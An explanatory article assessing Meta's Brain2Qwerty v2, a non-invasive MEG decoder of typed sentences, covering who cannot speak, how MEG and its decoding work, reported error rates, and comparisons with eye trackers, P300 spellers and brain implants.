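# From Brain2Qwerty v2 to a communication aid for patients who cannot speak

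## Who cannot speak, and what a magnetic brain scanner records

A brain–computer interface for communication records brain activity and turns it into words, for people who know what they want to say but cannot move the muscles needed to say it. The most accurate interfaces so far use electrodes that a surgeon implants in or on the brain. In June 2026 FAIR, Meta's artificial-intelligence research laboratory, presented Brain2Qwerty v2, which needs no surgery and reconstructs typed sentences from the magnetic field around the head. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system made about two errors for every five words, and presents it as a step towards restoring communication after brain injury. However, The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* points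 out that the nine participants were healthy volunteers who were physically typing.

People lose speech for quite different reasons, and a system that reads typing from the brain bears on only some of them.

### Why people cannot speak

People with anarthria cannot speak because the brain can no longer control the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, but their language is intact. Causes include a stroke in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Some people with ALS lose their speech while they can still use their hands, and a phone that reads their typing aloud will serve them better than any brain scanner. A decoder is worth considering for people who have also lost the use of their hands.

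Locked-in syndrome is a near-total paralysis in which the person stays aware. The usual cause is a stroke in the front part of the pons, a section of the brainstem through which motor fibres run from the brain to the limbs, face and throat. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) explains that the stroke mostly spares the cerebrum above the pons, where language and the intention to move arise. The American Congress of Rehabilitation Medicine recommends that doctors look for five signs: eyes that stay open, basic cognitive abilities, a very faint voice or none, paralysis or weakness of all four limbs, and communication mainly by eye movements or blinking.

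Clinicians distinguish three forms of locked-in syndrome. In the classical form, the person can still blink and move their eyes up and down. In the incomplete form, the person can also make some other movement, usually with the fingers or toes according to *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*, so a few of these patients may be able to press a switch or even a key. In the complete form, the person cannot move even their eyes, so a doctor has no behaviour to go by and needs a recording of brain activity to establish that the patient is conscious.

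The course of the condition also depends on its cause. After a brainstem stroke or an injury, it tends to stay the same or improve, whereas a person with ALS may pass through the incomplete and classical forms and end in the complete one, according to *Boosting brain–computer interfaces with functional electrical stimulation*. The term "preserved cognition" also needs some qualification, because many patients have lasting difficulties with complex sentences, working memory, mental calculation and impulse control, according to Voity and colleagues.

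Most people with classical locked-in syndrome can still communicate. They answer yes or no by blinking, pick letters from a transparent board by looking at them, or control a computer with an eye tracker. These methods are slow, but people with locked-in syndrome often report a satisfactory quality of life, which *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication* attributes mostly to their being able to communicate and act for themselves.

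Locked-in syndrome is rare. The best count comes from Norway, where every hospital must refer locked-in patients to one national unit. In 2021 that unit's registry held 51 people who had been in a classical, incomplete or complete locked-in state for more than six weeks. In a population of 5.5 million, that is about 9 per million, close to the 8 per million that *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication* gives for Western Europe. The Norwegian figure probably understates need because, according to Sunnaas Rehabilitation Hospital's *Norwegian National Unit for Rehabilitation of Locked-in Syndrome*, the unit serves patients whose condition follows an acquired brain injury, which would leave out most people with ALS. Counts that include more conditions are less certain. *Clinician awareness of brain computer interfaces* gives an order of magnitude at best, because its researchers asked Canadian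 physicians how many patients in their area had conditions including ALS with loss of all motor control, brainstem stroke and high spinal cord injury, then removed the extreme answers and scaled the rest up to the national population.

In aphasia, by contrast, the damage affects language itself, most often because of a stroke in the left half of the brain. People with aphasia may be able to move their mouth and fingers normally and still fail to find words, order them or understand them. Aphasia generally impairs writing as well as speech, so neither a keyboard nor a program that infers which keys someone means to press would solve the problem. It is also far more common than locked-in syndrome.

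Disorders of consciousness prevent speech and typing because awareness is absent or intermittent. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* describes two of them. In unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the patient's eyes open but there is no sign of consciousness. In a minimally conscious state, the patient shows intermittent signs of consciousness that do not amount to communication. Lasting disorders of consciousness are rare, and Løvstad and Becker warn in *Vedvarende bevissthetsforstyrrelse etter hjerneskade* that misdiagnosis is common. Doctors can mistake a locked-in patient, who is fully aware, for one in a coma or a minimally conscious state. The French survey gives the usual delay before the right diagnosis as 2.5 months to 4–6 years. A relative was the first to notice that the patient was aware in 55% of cases, and the treating physicians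 were first in 23%.

Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) refers to "the millions of people" whose brain lesions prevent them from communicating. If the Norwegian rate held worldwide, which nobody has shown, about 70,000 people would have locked-in syndrome after a brain injury. Most of the millions must therefore have another condition. For many it will be aphasia, and it is much less clear that the brain of someone with aphasia contains an intact sentence for a decoder to recover.

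### The brain's magnetic field

Nerve cells signal to one another using small electric currents, and every electric current produces a magnetic field. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records that field from outside the head. The pyramidal cells of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contribute most to it. Their long branches, called dendrites, run parallel to one another. When a signal arrives from another cell, current flows along the inside of the dendrite. The field of one cell is much too weak to detect, but when tens of thousands of neighbouring cells are active together, their parallel currents add up and produce a field strong enough to detect outside the head.

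A rough calculation shows how large it is. Treat the active patch as one short stretch of current with strength $Q$ (the current multiplied by its length). At a distance $r$ to the side of it, the field is

$$B = \frac{\mu_0}{4\pi}\,\frac{Q}{r^2}$$

where $\mu_0/4\pi$ is 10⁻⁷ in standard units. A typical patch might have a $Q$ of 10⁻⁸ ampere-metres. A sensor 5 centimetres away would then register 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁸ / 0.05², or 4 × 10⁻¹³ tesla, the tesla being the unit of magnetic field. (The true value is lower, since currents flowing back through the surrounding tissue cancel part of the field.) Distance enters as a square, so a sensor at half the distance would pick up four times the field. That is a strong reason to get sensors as near to the scalp as possible.

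Measurements agree with the estimate. *Spatiotemporal imaging of complexity* puts the brain's spontaneous signals on the order of 10⁻¹³ tesla. *Magnetoencephalography* gives a range from 10⁻¹⁴ tesla or less, for the brain's response to a stimulus, to about 10⁻¹² tesla during epileptic discharges. The Earth's field is around 5 × 10⁻⁵ tesla, about 500 million times stronger than the spontaneous signal. Passing traffic and nearby wiring also produce disturbances that would swamp the signal, so MEG normally takes place in a magnetically shielded room, whose metal walls keep out the Earth's field and the building's magnetic noise. Unlike an MRI machine, an MEG scanner does not expose the person being recorded to any field or radiation.

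Electroencephalography (EEG) is older and much more common. Its scalp electrodes pick up the electrical side of the same activity, the currents that flow outside the cells and spread through the head. Because bone conducts electricity badly, these currents spread sideways before they reach the scalp, and a small active patch of cortex shows up as a broad smear of voltage. The shape of the smear varies with the thickness of the bone, its natural openings and any previous surgery. Magnetic fields pass through bone almost unchanged. *The Role of Functional Neuroimaging in Pre-Surgical Epilepsy Evaluation* describes this as a practical benefit for people with openings in the skull from injury or surgery, because EEG would need a very accurate model of the damaged bone to locate activity, while MEG largely avoids this problem.

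*Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* points out that the skull still affects the magnetic field, because the boundaries between bone, fluid and brain shape the spreading currents, which contribute to the field. Currents that point straight out towards the scalp produce hardly any field outside the head, so MEG mainly picks up currents that run parallel to the skull, which arise in the walls of the cortex's folds. This is convenient for studying typing, since much of the area that controls the hand lies in the wall of such a fold.

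MEG tracks brain activity from one millisecond to the next, and *Superconducting Quantum Magnetometers for Brain Investigations* gives its spatial resolution as about 2 to 5 millimetres. That range describes how closely analysts can locate a source of activity under suitable conditions. Even with that precision, they may be unable to distinguish the movement for one key from the movement for the key next to it.

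Two kinds of sensor can record the brain's magnetic fields. A conventional MEG scanner is a fixed helmet of superconducting sensors (SQUIDs), which work only while liquid helium keeps them extremely cold. The scanner at the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language (BCBL), Meta's partner in the Brain2Qwerty work, has 306 sensors and can record a person sitting or lying down, according to BCBL's *MEG* (2019).

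The alternative is the optically pumped magnetometer (OPM), a small sensor that shines laser light through an atomic vapour and measures the magnetic field from how the vapour changes the light. It needs no helium and can be worn on the head, close to the scalp.

### From a recording to a sentence

The scanner outputs several hundred fluctuating signals, and the decoder is the whole program that turns them into text. It learns from stretches of recording, each paired with the sentence the person was producing at the time. In Brain2Qwerty v2, a first stage called the encoder predicts letters from the recording, and a language model then turns them into a plausible sentence.

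Researchers score the result by counting the corrections it would need. For the word error rate (WER), Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, give the standard formula:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the decoder substituted, $D$ the number it dropped, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the intended text. The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, but with letters instead of words. Meta prefers to quote "word accuracy", which is 100% minus the WER, so a WER of 39% is an accuracy of 61%. The WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit to how many words a decoder can add. Yang and colleagues cite a speech-synthesis method with a WER of 105.4%.

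Neither rate measures whether a reader would understand the intended message. Suppose a patient intends "do not call my sister". If the decoder produces "do not cal my sistr", two of the five words are wrong, a WER of 40%, and two of the 17 letters are missing, a CER of 12%, but any reader would understand it. If the decoder produces "do call my sister", the WER is only 20%, but the instruction is reversed. Decoders that finish with a language model seldom misspell anything, so their mistakes tend to be of this more dangerous kind, fluent sentences with a wrong word or a crucial word missing. The language model may also account for much of a good final score, so Yang and colleagues distinguish between what a system reads from the brain and the transcript it produces with the model's help.

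People's heads and brains differ, and so does the way they sit in the scanner. Each new user therefore has to supply their own recordings to calibrate a decoder before it works for them. The amount needed varies widely with the method and the vocabulary. In an implant study by Card and colleagues (2024), summarised by Yang and colleagues, 30 minutes of recordings on the first day gave a word error rate (WER) of 0.44% on a 50-word vocabulary. Another 1.4 hours on the second day gave 9.8% on a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Each participant in the Brain2Qwerty v2 study spent 10 hours in the scanner.

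Those 10 hours were also unusually helpful because the participants could type, so the keyboard recorded what each of them wrote, for comparison with the brain signals. A locked-in patient cannot provide that record. Two days after Meta's announcement, The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) raised the same objection, adding that the system needs a room-sized scanner and cannot work in real time. Only the last point is in dispute, because Meta describes the pipeline as capable of real-time decoding. What separates Brain2Qwerty v2, which worked in healthy people at a keyboard, from an aid that a patient who can neither speak nor type could use?

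## What Brain2Qwerty v2 achieved with healthy typists

Press reports often credit Brain2Qwerty v2 with features of v1. The two are easy to confuse because *Nature Neuroscience* published the v1 paper on 29 June 2026, the same day that Meta announced v2. But they require different things from the person typing, which matters for anyone who cannot type.

### Version 1 and its keystroke times

The v1 study, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), recruited 35 healthy, right-handed native Spanish speakers at BCBL. All of them could touch-type, and to qualify they had to type dictated words with at least 80% accuracy on a keyboard hidden under a cardboard box. Twenty typed while wearing an EEG cap and 20 typed in an MEG scanner, including five who did both. A piece of metal spoiled one MEG recording, leaving 19. Each session contained a little under an hour of recording.

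Participants read a sentence on a screen one word at a time. A cross then appeared for 1.5 seconds, and when it disappeared they typed the sentence from memory, without using the backspace key. The screen did not show what they typed, because their eye movements while reading it could have given the decoder clues about the text. Instead, a small square in the middle of the screen turned by 10 degrees at every keystroke, which kept their eyes still. Ordinary keyboards disturb magnetic recordings, so the researchers fitted a keyboard with silver springs.

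The preprint gives the typing speed as 152 characters per minute, and *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgically implanted* (Dolan, 2026) repeats this figure. It is inconsistent with the study's other numbers. The MEG participants typed 193,000 characters in about 5,100 sentences, or 38 characters per sentence, and the average sentence took 5.7 seconds. That is a keystroke every 0.15 seconds, or about 400 characters per minute, which is a plausible speed for skilled typists.

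The v1 decoder worked one keystroke at a time. For each key press it took half a second of the recording, from 0.2 seconds before the press to 0.3 seconds after it, and estimated which of 29 classes of key the person had pressed. A first neural network looked for patterns across the sensors, with one layer adjusted to each participant. A second network, a transformer, then revised each guess in the light of the others in the sentence. Finally an N-gram model, which holds statistics on how often short runs of letters occur, pulled the result towards likely Spanish. For each letter $c_i$, v1 added two scores:

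$$\text{score}(c_i) = \log p_{\text{brain}}(c_i) + \alpha \, L(c_i \mid \text{preceding letters})$$

Here $p_{\text{brain}}$ is the probability from the two networks, $L$ is the N-gram model's score, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the N-gram model gets. The researchers tried a range of values for $\alpha$ and chose 5.

In one example, the sentence was "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks). The first network produced "el gefedisio suiera noa riestii", the transformer improved this to "el geneficon cupera los riesgoo", and the N-gram model produced the correct sentence. In another trial, the participant typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis", and v1 still returned the correct sentence. This correction helps a careless typist, but it also means the final text depends partly on what Spanish sentences usually look like.

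The published version of *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average character error rate (CER) of 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG. The preprint gave 32% and 67%, and readers may come across either pair of figures. In the published version, individual MEG participants ranged from 18% to 47%. With EEG, errors were so frequent that the output seldom made sense. A simple classifier that only had to tell the left hand from the right also did better with MEG, at 74% correct compared with 64% for EEG and about 50% for guessing. The two groups were mostly different people, but the gap between MEG and EEG is too large for that to explain it. For v2, Meta recorded only MEG.

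The researchers grouped sentences with similar wording and put each group entirely into one of three sets, with 80% for training, 10% for adjusting the system and 10% for the final test. This prevented the decoder from scoring well by memorising a sentence and recognising a close variant of it. However, the experiment used only 128 different sentences, so the averages in the preprint come from about 13 test sentences, typed repeatedly by 19 people. The decoder did much worse on words that never occurred in the training set, with a CER of 68% before the N-gram correction.

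The method also had a possible flaw. With a keystroke every 0.15 seconds, each half-second window overlaps its neighbours, and a network that receives all the windows of a sentence might work out the typing rhythm from the overlaps. Since people type some letter combinations faster than others, rhythm alone could reveal part of the text. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG signals with artificial ones that kept the same arrangement of windows. Accuracy, averaged so that rare and common characters count equally, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, where chance is 3.45%. Rhythm therefore contributes very little, and v1 depends on the content of the recordings.

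However, v1 needed the exact time of every keystroke even after training, so in that form it could not have become an aid for someone who cannot press keys.

### What the nine participants did for version 2

For v2, the nine volunteers each spent 10 hours in the scanner, listening to sentences and, after a brief pause, typing each one without seeing the text. The decoder used only the recordings from the typing phase. The Next Web, citing Gizmodo, reports that the study took place in San Sebastián, where BCBL has the scanner used for v1. The sentences were in English, according to *Text Without Typing*, whereas v1 used Spanish ones.

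The 22,000 sentences average about 2,400 per person, nearly ten times as many as each MEG participant typed for v1, and were far more varied, according to The Decoder. As in v1, participants briefly held a given sentence in memory and then typed it, which is a simpler mental task than putting one's own thoughts into words.

### How version 2 turns the recording into a sentence

The v2 decoder has three stages, which deal with letters, words and whole sentences.

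The first stage, the encoder, combines a convolutional network, which picks out short local patterns in the signals, with a conformer, which also relates moments further apart. *Myovox* (2026), a paper on reading speech from the facial muscles, identifies the training method as connectionist temporal classification (CTC). CTC is common in speech recognition and allows v2 to work without keystroke times.

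With CTC, the encoder divides the recording into many short steps. At each step it gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank", which means that no new letter starts here. The simplest way to get text is to take the most probable symbol at each step, merge adjacent repeats and then delete the blanks. If a dash stands for a blank, "rr-oo-a-dd" and "-r-oa--d-" both become "road". A double letter needs a blank in the middle, so the encoder has to produce something like "al-lowed" for "allowed".

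Many different step-by-step sequences thus lead to the same sentence, and training counts all of them. If $x$ is the recording and $y$ the correct sentence, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in A(y)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t)$$

where $A(y)$ is the set of all sequences that reduce to $y$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $p_t(\pi_t)$ is the encoder's probability for the symbol at step $t$. Training adjusts the encoder to make this sum as large as possible. The calculation requires the correct sentence, but it does not require the moment at which each letter occurred.

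The second stage is the aligner, a small neural network. For every letter, the encoder produces a list of numbers (an embedding) as well as the letter itself. The aligner transforms these lists, splits them into words at the spaces the encoder predicted, and averages the lists within each word, so that the four letters of "cars" yield one representation of the whole word. During training, Meta's researchers pushed that representation towards the one the language model already uses for "cars" and away from those of other words. The language model therefore receives more information than a string of misspelled letters. But if the encoder misses a space, the aligner averages two words together.

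The last stage is Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters. It receives both the letters and the word representations and writes a sentence one piece at a time. The researchers adapted it to the task with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter. They trained one adapter for each of the nine participants and then averaged the adapters.

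Three AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did some of the tuning, changing the code and running experiments to lower the error rate. According to The Decoder, they found several adjustments that helped with every participant, such as shorter prompts for the language model, and clearly beat a standard optimisation method. When the researchers gave them a more open-ended task, the agents' extensive changes crashed most of the computing jobs. Engineers at Meta chose the final settings by hand.

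### Better words, worse letters

The researchers compared the full system with two simpler ones: the encoder alone, and the encoder followed by the N-gram correction that v1 had used. The Decoder gives these averages:

| Method | Word error rate (WER) | Character error rate (CER) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with N-gram correction | 43% | 26% |
| Full v2, with aligner and Qwen3-4B | 39% | 31% |

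The word error rate (WER) falls by 16 points from the first row to the last. The N-gram model, a much older and simpler technique, accounts for 12 of those points, and the aligner and the language model together add only four. *Myovox* reports that the v2 researchers concluded that the encoder's quality matters most. *Text Without Typing* gives 43% as the error rate of v1, but according to The Decoder, that figure comes from applying v1's correction method to the new encoder's output, so it does not measure the improvement from v1 to v2.

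That progress is hard to measure. With an N-gram model at the end, v1 had a CER of 29% and v2 has one of 26%, a small difference given that the experiments used different people, languages and sentences. The larger achievement is that v2 gets about the same proportion of letters right without any keystroke times. Tory Green, a co-founder of the computing company io.net, thinks the improvement came almost entirely from having ten times more data (InfoQ, 2026). That view fits the language model's modest contribution and the fact that accuracy was still rising when the data ran out. But the encoder also changed, so comparing v1 with v2 cannot separate its effect from that of the extra data.

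The odd feature of the table is that the full system has the lowest WER and the highest CER. An output from the worst-performing participant helps to explain it. The participant typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and the decoder produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Both sentences have seven words, and only "not" is the same in both, in the same place. That makes six substitutions, with nothing dropped or added:

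$$\text{WER} = \frac{6 + 0 + 0}{7} \approx 86\%$$

Turning the first sentence into the second takes about 15 letter changes. The intended sentence has 27 letters, so the CER is about 56%.

Suppose the encoder alone had produced the invented sentence "cats are nit allowes om this roaf". Five words out of seven are wrong, a WER of 71%, but only five letters out of 27, a CER of 19%. Most readers could guess the meaning, and a language model could often correct the sentence, which would bring both error rates to zero. When the model fails, it produces something like the sentence about the stairs. The WER then rises only slightly, because most of the words were already wrong, while the CER roughly triples. If the model corrected three out of five such sentences and failed on the other two, the average WER would fall from 71% to 34% and the average CER would rise from 19% to 22%. The real figures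 show the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues consider the WER more relevant than the CER because communication depends on meaning. They also calculated a semantic error rate, which measures how far the output's meaning is from that of the intended sentence, and the full system did best on that too. Their preference for the WER is reasonable when judging average performance, but it is less reassuring for a single message, because nothing alerts the reader to a fluent mistake.

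### Differences between participants

WER also varied widely between participants around the 39% average. The best participant had a WER of 22%, and Brain2Qwerty v2 got 28% of that person's sentences completely right. The share of that person's sentences with at most one wrong word was 47% according to The Decoder, half according to the abstract by Zhang and colleagues, and "more than half" according to Meta's announcement.

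*Text Without Typing* reports a WER of 47.8% for the median participant, well above the average of 39%. Both figures can be true of the same system only if the participants fall into two distinct groups. At least five of the nine must have had a WER of 47.8% or higher, so the other four must have averaged 28% or less. The median may instead come from a different version of the system. If it does describe the final version, the system got nearly half of the typical participant's words wrong, considerably more than the average suggests.

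Meta compares its 61% word accuracy with 8% for "other non-invasive methods". The 8% probably comes from an earlier study using functional MRI (fMRI), which follows slow changes in blood flow, since The Decoder cites one with a WER of 92 to 94%. Lévy and colleagues describe fMRI work by Tang and colleagues (2023) that decoded the meaning of sentences people perceived. If Meta meant that study, the comparison is between different tasks as well as different scanners, because listeners do nothing comparable to the separate finger movement a typist makes for every letter. Implanted systems for typing are a closer comparison, and v2 is far behind them, since The Decoder puts their WER below 2%.

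### The signal comes mainly from finger movements

To type a sentence, a person has to remember it, spell it and move their fingers, and a decoder might pick up brain activity from any of these steps. According to The Decoder, v2 mainly uses activity from the motor cortex, the strip of the brain that controls movement. The most detailed evidence on this comes from v1.

If a decoder relies on finger movements, it should confuse keys that are close together on the keyboard, regardless of their letters. Lévy and colleagues found this pattern in v1, with a correlation of 0.73 between the distance between two keys and how often v1 confused them. They also used an algorithm that had no information about hands to sort the first network's internal representations into two groups. One group contained the left-hand keys and the other the right-hand keys. With up to ten groups, the division still followed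 the keyboard layout.

Typing errors provided another test. Before the N-gram correction, v1 had a CER, measured against the letter the participant should have typed, of 38% for correctly typed letters and 65% for letters where a finger had slipped and hit the wrong key. If v1 had been decoding the spelling the participant had in mind, a slip of the finger should have made little difference.

Even the first network alone, which does not use the rest of the sentence, still identified the intended letter in about 29% of the slips, whereas always choosing the most common character would be right about 14% of the time. Lévy and colleagues take the analysis of typing errors as a sign that v1 also draws on higher-level mental processes. A simpler explanation may be that a slip often lands on the key next to the right one, so the movement is nearly the same. Dolan mentions a companion preprint,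 based on the same recordings, which found that the brain's planning of words, syllables and letters is detectable before the keys go down. The recordings therefore contain some information about language, even if the decoder relies mostly on movement.

A simple classifier was most accurate about 40 milliseconds after the key press, and v1's windows continued for 300 milliseconds after it. By then the brain is also receiving sensations from the fingertip. The decoder may therefore have learned partly from the feeling of pressing a key, which a paralysed person who tries to press one will not have.

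Some researchers consider the reliance on movement a fundamental problem. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding words from brain recordings, calls the Brain2Qwerty results interesting but says there is "currently no clear path" for patients who cannot move their fingers to use typing-based decoding. Its researchers work on a rival approach, decoding speech. Still, studies of healthy typists cannot show whether a paralysed person's attempt to type produces a similar enough signal.

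### Limits, and what other laboratories can check

The v1 preprint listed several obstacles to clinical use. The system depended on keystrokes, healthy participants and a fixed scanner, and it could produce text only after each sentence ended. Lévy and colleagues thought the method might suit people with a degenerative disease who can still move their hands. For people who are locked in, they suggested replacing typing with imagined typing or building decoders that carry over from one person to another.

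Version 2 removed the need for keystroke times, but most of the other obstacles remain. The Decoder adds another, the large differences between participants. The researchers point to wearable sensors as an alternative to the scanner.

Brain2Qwerty v2 removed only one obstacle, the need for exact keystroke timing, and several reports miss this. The Next Web states that the current design "even needs to know exactly when the user presses each key", which is true only of v1. It also wrongly presents the comparison between MEG and EEG as part of the v2 study.

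The same article says Meta released "the code and the dataset", and InfoQ also says readers can download the training data. According to Meta's announcement, however, Meta released the training code for both versions and BCBL released the recordings from v1. The announcement does not offer the 90 hours of recordings used for v2. Other laboratories can therefore test v1 and train v2's architecture on their own data, but they would need the recordings from the nine participants to check the 39% itself.

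## Deciding how good a communication aid has to be

A typing aid with a word error rate (WER) of 39% would greatly help someone with no means of communication, but it would be worse than an eye tracker for someone who can already write accurate sentences with one. Any standard for a magnetic typing aid therefore has to start from what the same patient could use instead, with or without surgery.

### Letter boards, eye trackers and EEG spellers

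The simplest aid is a letter board and a helper. In one common method, the helper reads out the rows of the board until the person blinks at the right one, then reads out the letters in that row until the person blinks again. On a board of five rows and five columns, it takes an average of three calls to find the row and three more to find the letter. At one call a second, that is ten letters a minute, or two words a minute at five characters a word. A board needs no power supply or calibration, and the helper can check each letter immediately. But it requires a helper for the whole conversation, allows no privacy, and fails if the person cannot signal reliably.

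With an eye tracker, a camera follows the eyes and a computer selects whichever letter the person looks at for long enough. Without word prediction, someone who needs two seconds per letter writes six words a minute, and someone who needs one second writes twelve. The person can see each letter appear and correct it. Somebody has to position the camera, and the person has to look at a series of points to calibrate the tracker. Drooping eyelids, involuntary eye movements and glare can disrupt the tracking. An ordinary on-screen keyboard is hard to use for someone who can only move their eyes up and down, and an eye tracker is no use to someone with complete locked-in syndrome.

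Daniel Rubin, a neurologist who develops implants, argues in Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis* that eye-gaze systems take far too long for many people. The hospital group adds that patients often find communication devices slow, error-prone and difficult, and that some give them up. Rubin's centre has research agreements with several implant companies, so this is not a neutral survey of users.

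The P300 speller, which Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin introduced in 1988, requires only the muscles that move the eyes. The person wears an EEG cap and looks at a grid of, say, six rows and six columns of letters and digits. The rows and columns flash one at a time in random order, and the person silently counts the flashes of the letter they want. Only two of every twelve flashes include that letter. A rare event that someone is waiting for produces a positive voltage on the scalp roughly 300 milliseconds later, which gives the P300 its name. The computer finds the row and the column whose flashes produced the strongest response and selects the letter where they cross.

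The response to a single flash is hard to pick out from the rest of the EEG, so the computer averages over many rounds of flashes. Averaging ten rounds reduces random noise by a factor of about three, the square root of ten. At six flashes a second, one round takes two seconds and ten rounds take 20. With a four-second pause for the person to find the next letter, the speller produces 2.5 letters, or about half a word, a minute. Fewer rounds would make it faster but less accurate. A helper also has to fit the cap and check the electrodes each time. The usual design works best when the person can look straight at the letter, so it is least useful to people who have lost control of their eyes and most need an alternative to eye tracking.

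### What implants have achieved

The most accurate speech implant belongs to a man with ALS and severe dysarthria, speech so slurred that only people used to it could understand him. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Card and colleagues (2024) recorded from 256 sites in his left precentral gyrus, part of the motor cortex, while he tried to speak. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, his WER was 2.7% within 16 hours of use according to the preprint, and 2.5% in the published paper. Card and colleagues compare this with about 5% for smartphone dictation and 1–2% for healthy people reading a paragraph aloud. Yang and colleagues put his speed at 31.6 words a minute.

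Before the implant, this man relied on caregivers who had learned to interpret his speech, or on a head-mouse, which moves a cursor as the user moves their head. The implant became his preferred way of talking to the research team, and he also used it with family, friends and colleagues.

A newer implant is closer to Brain2Qwerty because it decodes attempted typing. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested it in two people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs). The participants looked at a picture of a QWERTY keyboard on which each key corresponded to moving one finger up, down or into a curl, giving 30 movements across ten fingers. Electrodes in the motor cortex picked up each attempt, and an N-gram language model corrected the resulting text. The faster participant reached 110 characters,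 or 22 words, a minute with a WER of 1.6%. The other reached up to 47 characters a minute (Nature Asia, 2026), or about nine words.

One of the two participants had ALS and the other had a spinal cord injury. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* identifies the faster typist as the one with the injury, who could still speak, but Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts* has the diagnoses the other way round. If Scientific American is right, the headline figure of 22 words a minute comes from someone who did not need the device to converse, and the participant with ALS typed at less than half that speed. Smithsonian Magazine also gives the faster typist's accuracy as 95% and the slower one's as 81%. These figures are probably for single letters before correction, since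 95% would otherwise not fit with a WER of 1.6%.

Other speech implants have been faster but much less accurate. The participant in Willett and colleagues' *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), who also had ALS, produced 62 words a minute with a WER of 23.8% on the large vocabulary. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes a system for a person with severe paralysis of the limbs and vocal tract that produced 78 words a minute with a WER of 25%, and also generated a voice and an animated face. Both systems were slower than natural conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute.

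Most of these participants could still move some of the muscles they were trying to use. The one clear exception, a locked-in participant on a ventilator, did far worse. Yang and colleagues list a WER for this person's implant of 22% on a vocabulary of only 50 words and, at best, 48% with an open vocabulary, which is worse than Brain2Qwerty v2's average in healthy people. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the patient's condition may affect accuracy as much as the sensor does. Stroke is not necessarily an obstacle. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* reports an implant study that classified words with accuracies of 87.7% and 98.5% in two people who had lost their speech to a stroke. The second person had many more electrodes, set closer together.

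### The price of an operation

Opening the skull carries a risk of bleeding and infection, which studies this small cannot measure. If one operation in 20 led to a serious complication, there would still be a 90% chance (0.95²) that two participants would both avoid one. Two operations without a serious complication are therefore compatible with a complication rate that many patients would not accept. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* adds that the people who might benefit most are often the least able to undergo elective brain surgery.

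For these reasons, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reserves speech implants for people with severe and irreversible loss of speech or movement who cannot manage with conventional aids, and does not recommend them as a first treatment.

Evidence on long-term use comes from a handful of people over periods of months. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that the speech implant in Card and colleagues' study maintained a word accuracy of 97.5% for more than eight months. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (Luo, Angrick and colleagues, 2023) describes a different speech implant that worked for three months without recalibration in a person with ALS. Both participants in Jude and colleagues' study typed where they lived. But home use is not yet independent. The man in Card and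 colleagues' study could use his implant in his own time only after a researcher had connected and started the system.

### From word errors to whole messages

A patient wants to get a sentence across, and word accuracy gives a flattering idea of how often that would happen. If every word has the same chance $p$ of being right, and errors strike independently, a sentence of $n$ words comes out intact with probability

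$$P(\text{intact}) = p^{\,n}$$

At v2's average word accuracy of 61%, a seven-word sentence would have every word correct 3% of the time (0.61⁷). The table applies the same calculation to the implants.

| System | Words per minute | WER | Seven-word sentences intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, Willett and colleagues | 62 | 23.8% | 15% |
| Speech implant with animated face | 78 | 25% | 13% |
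| Speech implant, Card and colleagues | 31.6 | 2.5% | 84% |
| Typing implant, Jude and colleagues, faster typist | 22 | 1.6% | 89% |
| Implant in a locked-in person, open vocabulary | – | 48% | 1% |
| Brain2Qwerty v2, average | – | 39% | 3% |
| Brain2Qwerty v2, best participant | – | 22% | 18% |

By the same calculation, a decoder needs a WER of about 9% to get every word right in half of all seven-word sentences, and 1.5% to do so in nine out of ten. Only the best implants come near 1.5%.

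However, the best v2 participant did better than the formula predicts, with 28% of sentences perfect instead of 18%. One explanation is that the sentences were shorter than seven words. Those in the v1 study had five to eight words according to *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required*, and v2's may have been similar. The other explanation is that errors cluster, so that some sentences contain several and others none. The share of sentences with at most one wrong word helps to separate the two:

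| At 78% word accuracy | Perfect | At most one wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 5 words | 29% | 70% |
| Independent errors, 7 words | 18% | 52% |
| Independent errors, 8 words | 14% | 45% |
| Best v2 participant, from The Decoder | 28% | 47% |

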